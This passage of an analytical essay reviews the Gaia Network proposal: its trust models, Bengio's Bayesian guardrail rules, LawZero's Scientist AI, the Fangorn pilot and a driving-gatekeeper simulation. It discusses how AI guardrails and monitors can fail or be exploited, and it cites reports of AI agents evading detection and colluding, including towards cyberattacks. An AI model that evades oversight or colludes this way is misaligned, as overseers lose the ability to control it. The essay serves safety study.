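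A majority also means little if one person can open a thousand accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The usual defences are to have an authority check identities or to make each new account require expense or effort. In the project's plans, a new node would have to earn trust by sharing information that others find useful. That takes real effort, but AI has made it much easier to produce plausible studies in bulk, and fake nodes could vouch for one another. The simplest weighting scheme Kaufmann mentions, a "beauty contest" that adds up the credit other studies have given, would be the easiest to cheat.

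Local data are Gaia's best protection. A farm that plants the new strain and keeps getting gains of 10% will learn to distrust the studies that predicted 20%. This should work well for claims that many participants can test often. But a patient attacker could be accurate about small matters for years and then lie once about something important. This has already happened in open-source software. A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems, spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust and then planted a backdoor. A developer discovered it in 2024, and only looked because logins had become half a second slower.

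The resilience claim depends on trust models, which estimate how likely a source is to be bogus based on its identity and past behaviour. Digital Gaia did not fully implement them. In a comment on *Gaia Network*, Kaufmann said that a small, controlled pilot could do without them but that they would matter at scale. They would be "just more models" on the network, so an attacker could contaminate them too.

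### Gaia as a gatekeeper

The safety case builds on this accuracy claim. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had proposed an "AI scientist", a broad probabilistic model of the world that would judge the safety of high-stakes actions by other AI systems. It would have to account for its own uncertainty so that it did not confidently approve a dangerous action. Kaufmann argues that Gaia's decision engines could do this job together. They would simulate a proposed action with the network's models, average over those models to estimate the probability of each outcome, and check the outcomes against the preferences and limits that participants had already shared for everyday purposes. AI safety would then be a "fringe benefit" of better science and business decisions.

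Averaging is a weak point in this argument. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, it may approve a harmful action when the member who is right is in the minority. Using the highest estimate instead ensures that the committee never underestimates the risk.

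Some theories are more plausible than others, so the paper gives two rules to limit which ones can trigger the alarm. The first uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The second keeps every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all others at least as probable. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories kept.

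Suppose an AI wants to release a new soil bacterium, and the limit on risk is 2%. Three theories have posteriors of 90%, 8% and 2%, and put the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, 5% and 60%. These invented figures give:

| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 1.7% | Allow |
| Highest estimate among admitted theories, α = 0.1 | 0.1% | Allow |
| Highest estimate among admitted theories, α = 0.05 | 5% | Block |
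| Highest estimate among admitted theories, α = 0.01 | 60% | Block |
| Highest posterior × harm | 60% | Block |

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the second rule's estimate is never below the true risk. If that prior is one in a thousand and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below 0.00001. With α that small, some very far-fetched theories will be able to block an action. The first rule's guarantee holds only after enough independent data from an unchanging source, and Bengio and colleagues do not say how much is enough.

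Both guarantees also require the true theory to have a nonzero prior, as Gaia's convergence does. If the prior excludes the true theory and the data are independent, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth. A bound based on those theories may not hold in the real world.

In the paper's experiment, an agent plays a game of up to 25 turns, choosing one of ten actions each turn. It tries to earn a high reward without knowing at first how much each action tends to give, and it dies if a reward exceeds a set limit. Over 10,000 games per setting, the averaging guardrail prevented all deaths when the permitted risk was low but let the agent die often when it was higher. With a small α, the second rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With middling values of α, the second rule did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes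 worse. A guardrail that permits a 10% risk of death on each turn permits a 93% chance of death over 25 turns. This accumulation of risk matters for a network that would answer millions of queries.

Gaia could adopt a cautious rule because it keeps rival models instead of merging them, but its pooling step would get in the way. Kaufmann explains in a footnote that pooling produces a single distribution whose parameters are an average of the studies' parameters, not a mixture of the studies' distributions. If one study found that the bacterium leaves neighbouring crops unharmed and another found that it cuts their yield by 20%, each with a variance of 4, simple pooling would give a loss of 10% with a variance of 2. The chance of a loss above 15% would then be about 1 in 5,000, compared with about 1 in 2 under a mixture, which keeps both findings. Partial pooling would restore some of the lost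 spread by treating the disagreement as real variation between places. A decision engine guarding against disasters would do better to query the separate studies.

Another difficulty is that, while sensor records are accurate, no data can distinguish a theory in which "harm" means actual harm from one in which it means recorded harm. Once someone tampers with the records, the data will support the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration until the first failure, so the guardrail could treat tampering itself as a harm. Gaia's agents would correct their models against sensor readings, so they would need some protection of this kind.

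### What Bengio is building now

Bengio's programme has advanced considerably since the Gaia posts. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAD $300 million.

The current design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates how probable statements about the world are. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training it on data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor then treats human writing as evidence to explain and is less likely to imitate it. Training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. When used as a guardrail, the predictor estimates the posterior probability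 that an action would cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold, with safety margins for approximation error. This is closer to averaging than to the 2024 rules.

The paper proves that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the training objective equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues, but does not prove, that both are small. Its reasoning is that a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster, and that nothing in its training pushes it to do so. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

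In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he believed the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the method would be that reliable in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

Gaia resembles this design less than it does Bengio's earlier sketch. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers even from choosing between versions of the predictor based on their accuracy after deployment, because that could favour versions that steer the world towards their own forecasts. Gaia's users would choose models this way, and the same agent would often both make the forecast and manage the field. Such an agent could improve its record by recommending whichever crop was easiest to predict. The 2026 argument also assumes that nobody has curated the data with hostile intent and covers only a single predictor, so it doesn't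 apply to an open network of many interacting predictors.

### A transparent economy

Kaufmann and Leventov's second safety argument does not depend on a gatekeeper. They write in *Gaia Network* that if much of the economy ran through Gaia, a rogue AI would have fewer ways to gather resources or scheme in secret.

Some of this is plausible. A company that suddenly bought far more computing power than its published plans required would stand out. But the network is also supposed to let participants keep their data private, and the first post left the design for private and secure inference to later documents. In a comment on Kaufmann's primer, Leventov pointed to zero-knowledge methods, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing it. These could show that a node had done its calculation correctly, but wouldn't by themselves reveal what its owner planned to do with the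 answer. A rogue AI could also operate outside the network, so the protection would be weak until nearly everyone had joined.

### Collusion, general AI and misuse

Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge that the AI agents on the network might collude against humanity and the biosphere. They believe that well-designed rules could rule this out with very high certainty. They say that Gaia follows, or could be made to follow, six principles that the researcher Eric Drexler proposed for preventing collusion among AI systems. But they also say that the principles need formal proof and that nobody has developed the concrete mechanisms. In a later reply to a reader, they called this a research bet.

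Two features of Gaia could make collusion easier. Agents that take their priors from the same pool will tend to make the same mistakes, so one agent's approval of another's plan is weaker evidence than it seems. A market in information also gives agents a way to pay each other. The danger has become less hypothetical since 2024. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which AI agents tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

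Because competition between agents would encourage developers to build general AI systems, which might subvert any protections against collusion, *Gaia Network* also asks whether to admit such systems at all. It leaves the question open, arguing that a first version of Gaia can do without an answer because the aim is to end the acute risk period and limit the spread of general agents by monitoring computing hardware. Putting off the question would be hard in practice. In the comments on the primer, Leventov said that building Gaia would not be feasible unless AI tools did most of the work, so capable AI systems would be writing the network's models even if the rules barred them from joining it.

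One reader asked what would stop bad actors from using Gaia to obtain dual-use information, which can be used for both good and harm. The reply dealt mainly with collusion and trust, for which the mechanisms did not yet exist, and left some kinds of bad actor to laws and other traditional forms of governance. But even perfect trust models would not help with this problem, because they filter out false contributions and would let through an accurate model of how a pathogen spreads. Gaia would then credit that model's publisher for every nat by which it improved anyone's predictions, including those of a person planning an attack.

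## The practical evidence: a land-use pilot and a driving simulation

Two projects offer some evidence on whether Gaia could work, each trying out a different part of the design. In 2023 Digital Gaia built a prototype in which models of separate plots of land shared what they had learned. In February 2025 Kaufmann and three co-authors published a simulation of highway traffic in which gatekeepers supervised some of the cars. The prototype had no gatekeeper, and the simulated cars did not draw on a network of models.

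### Fangorn

Digital Gaia named the prototype Fangorn, after the forest in *The Lord of the Rings*. Each node was a Gaia agent responsible for one polygon of land. It chose a model and data streams suited to that land, estimated the model's parameters and forecast how the land would change. If the model supported it, the node also recommended actions to improve the land's health. It then shared its estimates with other nodes through links that followed the world model's hierarchy. For example, two cacao plots might share an estimate of how fast cacao trees store carbon, while each kept its own estimate of its soil.

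According to *Gaia Network*, the team used ChatGPT with GPT-4 to condense knowledge from experts, scientific papers and field reports into a hierarchical model. The model was written in a small programming language based on NumPyro, a Python library for Bayesian inference. Kaufmann and Leventov compare this to the work that OAA would give to AI services. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that drafting is probably no longer the hard part, though checking the drafts against real land still takes seasons.

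The main partner was Savimbo, an organisation that manages several community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. Fangorn combined the projects' self-reported data with public satellite data to produce a versioned assessment of each project's past and likely future performance. Investors, donors and buyers of environmental credits could use these assessments to decide what to fund.

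Digital Gaia told potential users that proving environmental impact was the bottleneck for such projects, because existing methods cost too much for small ones and were too opaque to prevent greenwashing. Mongabay's *An Indigenous led biodiversity credit scheme in the Colombian Amazon* (2024) supports part of this, describing how carbon credits have set off land grabs and attracted middlemen, so that less of the money reaches communities. But Savimbo's own answer, developed with Indigenous leaders and smallholders, was a biodiversity credit with a deliberately simple method, in which each hectare can earn one credit. Buyers can understand that rule without trusting anyone's statistics, so Fangorn had to compete with simple rules as well as other companies' AI tools.

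### What the pilot showed

Kaufmann reported in a comment that the pilot had worked so well that its users kept calling to ask for a production version. Digital Gaia could not afford to build one, but it offered the live demo, source code and notebooks on request.

Users wanted more, which is some evidence that the tool was useful but weak evidence that its forecasts were accurate. Neither forum post gives an accuracy figure, the number of plots or users, or a comparison of predictions from nodes that shared their estimates and nodes that worked alone. The team could have run a modest test of the last point by holding back one season's data from some plots, forecasting that season with and without the other nodes' estimates, and comparing the errors. It could also have counted how often the true value fell inside the model's 90% ranges.

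Self-reported data make such a test more important, because pooling does not average out exaggerations in the same direction. If 25 projects each overstate their soil carbon by 1 tonne per hectare to sell credits, and each report has a standard error of 1 tonne, the pooled estimate is too high by five of its own standard errors. Kaufmann expected estimates from different sources to mostly corroborate each other and become easier to verify as farms joined, but in this example they would corroborate each other despite all being wrong.

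Satellite images can show that a claimed forest does not exist, but they reveal much less about carbon underground. The signed records in Kaufmann's white paper would not help verify that carbon, because they can show that a node calculated correctly but not that its inputs were true.

Fangorn also lacked the economics based on free energy and finished trust models, which are meant to catch such exaggeration. This is reasonable for a demonstration among partners who know one another, but it means Fangorn did not test how Gaia would work among strangers. One team also oversaw the modelling, so the pilot could not show whether models that different groups built separately would fit together.

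Kaufmann and Leventov called Fangorn a concrete demonstration that connecting real decisions to a shared world model is possible, valuable and "not that difficult". The pilot supports the claim that it is possible, on a small scale. Its value can't be judged without the missing comparison, and the difficulty lies largely in the parts that Digital Gaia left out.

### What would the network add?

A LessWrong commenter, whom Kaufmann addressed as Steven, questioned the value of the network itself. He had found the first post confusing and asked for examples of Gaia agents. The reply listed assistants that would recommend reading, plan lessons, manage investments or decide when to store energy. Steven pointed out that developers could already build all of these. Leventov conceded that joining a nearly empty network would bring little or no advantage.

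Steven then asked for a more specific story about a made-up person trying to build one AI tool, including the particular cost that person runs into and how Gaia would lower it. A real developer who confirmed that the cost existed would be even better. Steven had tried to read everything the authors linked and could not come up with such a story.

Kaufmann answered with the example of his own company, Digital Gaia. It had talked to people across agriculture, climate and conservation, and had concluded that the world underinvests in nature projects because nobody can check their results cheaply and without bias. A credit buyer might ask why a model assumed that a hectare had captured a certain amount of carbon this year, or a farmer might ask why it recommended rotating soybeans with alfalfa over growing maize alone. Kaufmann thought no closed commercial system could answer such questions in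 a way that outsiders could verify without seeing private data, however much its owner spent on data or computing.

Kaufmann expected adoption to happen in four steps. The first farmers would benefit immediately from models based on published science and field reports. Their results would improve the shared estimates, which would attract more farmers. The remaining uncertainty would give scientists a reason to run experiments. Finally, neighbouring industries would join. Indoor farms were already interested, and they would need models of energy use, which could then serve factories. He said the pilot had validated the first two steps.

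This is a much better answer than the list of assistants, because it starts from a problem customers had complained about. But the farmers' immediate benefit comes from an open, checkable model, which a developer could supply as a stand-alone tool. Only the second step depends on a network. To validate that step, Digital Gaia would have to show that estimates improved as nodes joined, and Kaufmann gave no figures for this.

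Another reply described an invented case in which a start-up, to keep its menu-planning app free, wants to sell anonymised data to hedge funds that trade food companies' shares. It has to negotiate with each fund separately and has no principled way to set a price. Gaia would find buyers and pay a fair price. According to the reply, Numerai, a hedge fund that collects predictions from outsiders, already runs something similar for the stock market, but Gaia could also sell the same data to food manufacturers and health agencies. The case depends on automatic pricing, which Digital Gaia had not worked out.

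### Who would join?

Agustín Covarrubias raised a broader objection in the comments under the *Primer*. After about two hours with the two posts, Covarrubias expected the project never to spread beyond a few niche users. It would have to change how scientists plan, fund, carry out and publish research, although most of them barely know Bayesian methods. It would also have to persuade businesses and individuals to use a complicated system for their own decisions, all before dangerous AI arrived. Even then, Covarrubias saw no reason for companies building general AI to adopt it. To Covarrubias, the plan also resembled cryptocurrency projects that promise to rebuild whole sectors of society, and it seemed like a solution looking for a problem because it originated outside AI safety.

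Leventov agreed completely that the plan was extremely ambitious and had a low chance of success. His main defence was that OAA was even harder, since far fewer scientists had heard of infra-Bayesianism than of ordinary Bayesian methods. He accepted that the first users would be very hard to win, but thought later ones would be much easier to convince. If enough AI systems came to plan with explicit world models, he argued, the benefit of sharing those models would be so large that something like Gaia would emerge almost "by default". He didn't know why AI companies would join, but said they might become convinced that the approach was safe, or economic pressure might force them. He said every AI safety plan faces the same problem.

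Covarrubias conceded that the cryptocurrency comparison had been a weak argument, and that Leventov's example of the Collective Intelligence Project, which started with governance and went on to work with OpenAI, was a fair precedent for a project moving into AI safety from elsewhere. Covarrubias was also more sceptical of OAA than of Gaia, though OAA was vaguer and so harder to judge. But the "by default" argument seemed to rest on many hidden premises, and Covarrubias still doubted that the project was feasible, though a "convincing MVP" (minimum viable product) could change that. The Gaia side replied that it was working on one in several ways and asked what evidence would be enough.

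Covarrubias was right to insist on a product. Gaia could be infeasible even though OAA is harder, and a working network could test the claim that developers will want to share models. Kaufmann wrote in the *Primer* that existing technology could deliver every capability he described and that his group was "already doing it", but the same post lists Fangorn as "coming soon".

### Gatekeepers on a simulated highway

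The next published work tested risk control. Walters and colleagues put 24 vehicles on a road in highway-env, a simple open-source driving simulator. Twelve were background traffic that changed lanes aggressively, and the other twelve were test cars that could each drive in one of two styles. A "Hotshot" car tailgates and cuts in to reach its target speed, while a "Defensive" car keeps its distance. Both styles follow fixed rules with no machine learning.

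A gatekeeper could override how its car was driven. Every five steps of the simulation, it ran 128 simulated futures, each 10 steps long, and estimated how badly things were likely to go. If the risk was too high, it switched the car to Defensive, then back to Hotshot when the danger had passed.

Walters and colleagues measured how badly a car drove by a loss with three penalties, for missing its target speed, for crashing, and for driving dangerously close to others. The last penalty grows with the square of the speed at which two cars approach each other, shrinks as the distance between them grows, and halves for each lane that separates them. Apart from a small extra penalty for being close at all, a car closing at 20 metres per second gets four times the penalty of one closing at 10 from the same distance in the same lane. The ratio falls to two if the faster car is one lane over from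 the vehicle it is approaching.

To connect this loss to free energy, Walters and colleagues turned it into a preference prior:

p̃(L) = e^(−βL) / Z

L is the loss, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how much the stakeholders mind a loss. If losses run from 0 to 10 and they consider the best outcome 1,000 times as desirable as the worst, β is ln(1000)/10, or about 0.69. The negative logarithm of the prior is βL plus a constant, so an outcome's "surprise" rises linearly with its loss.

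Cumulative Risk Exposure (CRE), the paper's metric, adds up these scores over the simulated future and counts later steps for less. In its full form it also includes an entropy term, which can reward or penalise uncertainty. The experiment left this term out, which reduced the metric to:

CRE = Σ γ^k × E[L at step k]

Here γ is the discount per step and E is the average over the 128 futures. In an invented example, γ is 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.3 on each of ten steps, starting now, so the CRE is 1.95. If the futures then include a 10% chance of a crash five steps ahead, which would add a loss of 10 points, the CRE rises by 0.59 to 2.54.

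The gatekeepers used a threshold of 2, switching cars to Defensive above 2.2 and back to Hotshot below 1.8. This 10% margin either way was meant to keep cars from flipping back and forth. Each gatekeeper acted on the average for its car's neighbourhood rather than the car's own figure. Suppose the car at 2.54 has three neighbours at 1.95, also with gatekeepers. The average is 2.10, so the car in danger stays in Hotshot. If the crash would also involve one of these neighbours, the average is 2.25 and all four switch to Defensive. Averaging can make cars yield for the good of the group, but it can also keep a car from reacting to a danger that only it faces.

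### Results

Each set-up ran 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps. A run stopped early if one of four tracked test cars crashed or if six or more vehicles piled up. For comparison, Walters and colleagues ran the simulation with all twelve test cars as Hotshots throughout, and again with all twelve as Defensive. The Hotshots drove closer to their target speed but crashed much more often and had a higher average loss.

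With gatekeepers in all twelve cars, the average loss fell well below both baselines around step 25. During the first half of the run, the cars scored about as well on speed as the Hotshots and nearly as well on safe distances as the Defensive cars. They also crashed as often as the Defensive cars in that half, but more often afterwards. For most of the run, between 10% and 40% of the test cars were in Defensive mode. Walters and colleagues suggest that stakeholders who want fewer crashes could raise the penalty for them.

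When only four cars had gatekeepers and the other eight always drove in Hotshot, there were slightly but measurably fewer crashes than in the Hotshot baseline. The paper's abstract nonetheless claims significant "positive externalities" even when few cars have gatekeepers, which would mean that other road users benefit too. The crash data are poor evidence for this, because the four cars tracked for collisions were the four with gatekeepers.

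The experiment shows that a system that looks ahead and intervenes selectively can combine most of the speed of one driving style with most of the safety of another, at least for a while. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead. Because the loss rewards both speed and caution, a moderate driving style, or a car that switched to Defensive at random a quarter of the time, might also beat the two extremes. Walters and colleagues didn't test either alternative, and they don't explain how the averages treat runs that ended early. This matters most late in the simulation, when more of the crash-prone runs have stopped.

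### What the simulation left out

Each gatekeeper could see every nearby vehicle perfectly and predicted possible futures in the same kind of simulated world it was protecting, so its world model was almost guaranteed to be right. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the model is wrong, which is where the theoretical case for Gaia is weakest.

Full visibility was also why Walters and colleagues dropped the entropy term. They acknowledge that this makes their metric the same as time-discounted expected utility, a standard tool that doesn't need free energy. It gives a certain loss of 2 the same score as a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, whereas a version of CRE that penalises unpredictable outcomes would rate the gamble as riskier. They expect the full metric to prove useful in later experiments where agents can't see everything.

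The paper also proposes hiding the stakeholders' preference prior from the agent that the gatekeeper supervises, so that the agent can't learn to exploit it. The simulation could not test this protection because its cars followed fixed rules and could not learn. A fairer test would train the drivers to go fast and see whether they found manoeuvres whose risk the gatekeeper underestimated.

Rare disasters are harder still for this method. Walters and colleagues made collisions fairly common so that they could measure them. If a crash has a 1% chance of happening within the next ten steps, there is about a 28% chance that none of 128 independent simulated futures will include it. If the crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that figure rises to 88%. More simulations would help for highway driving, but a gatekeeper for advanced AI would need a way to search for unlikely catastrophes rather than rely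 on random samples to include them.

The simulation also tested very little of the network itself. The gatekeepers exchanged local observations and risk estimates, but they all used the same model and loss. They didn't have to reconcile independently built models, pool posteriors or decide which agents to trust.

### From pilot to research group

The simulation came out of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs new researchers with project leads. Walters, a physicist and software developer, joined in February 2024 and worked with Kaufmann and Leventov on how a shared causal model of the world could help measure and improve the safety of AI systems. The code for the driving experiment dates from May 2024 and is public on GitHub, so others can rerun the experiment, which they can't do with the Fangorn pilot. Walters and Kaufmann, but not Leventov, wrote the resulting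 paper with Justice Sefas of the University of British Columbia and Thomas Kopinski of Fachhochschule Südwestfalen, a German university of applied sciences.

Kaufmann also presented the project to researchers working on stricter forms of assurance, in a monthly online series on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Gaia* is the recording of his talk on "distributed planetary-scale AI safety".

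By the time the paper appeared, Walters and Kopinski gave their affiliation as Gaia Lab, in Nuremberg and Meschede. Two wiki entries from ErUM-Data-Hub, a German network for data-intensive physics, describe the group's aims. *GAIA Lab*, from March 2025, expands the name as "General AI Agents" and gives the goal as safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence built on active inference and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *Gaia Lab*, which Kopinski last edited in July 2025, describes a decentralised research group that wants to build a safe global network of communicating world models, "asymptotically approaching a general intelligence".

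This is a considerable change from the first forum post, which left open whether to admit general AI systems to the network. In the July entry, a protocol through which models could communicate safely and people could vet them is still something the group "will establish".
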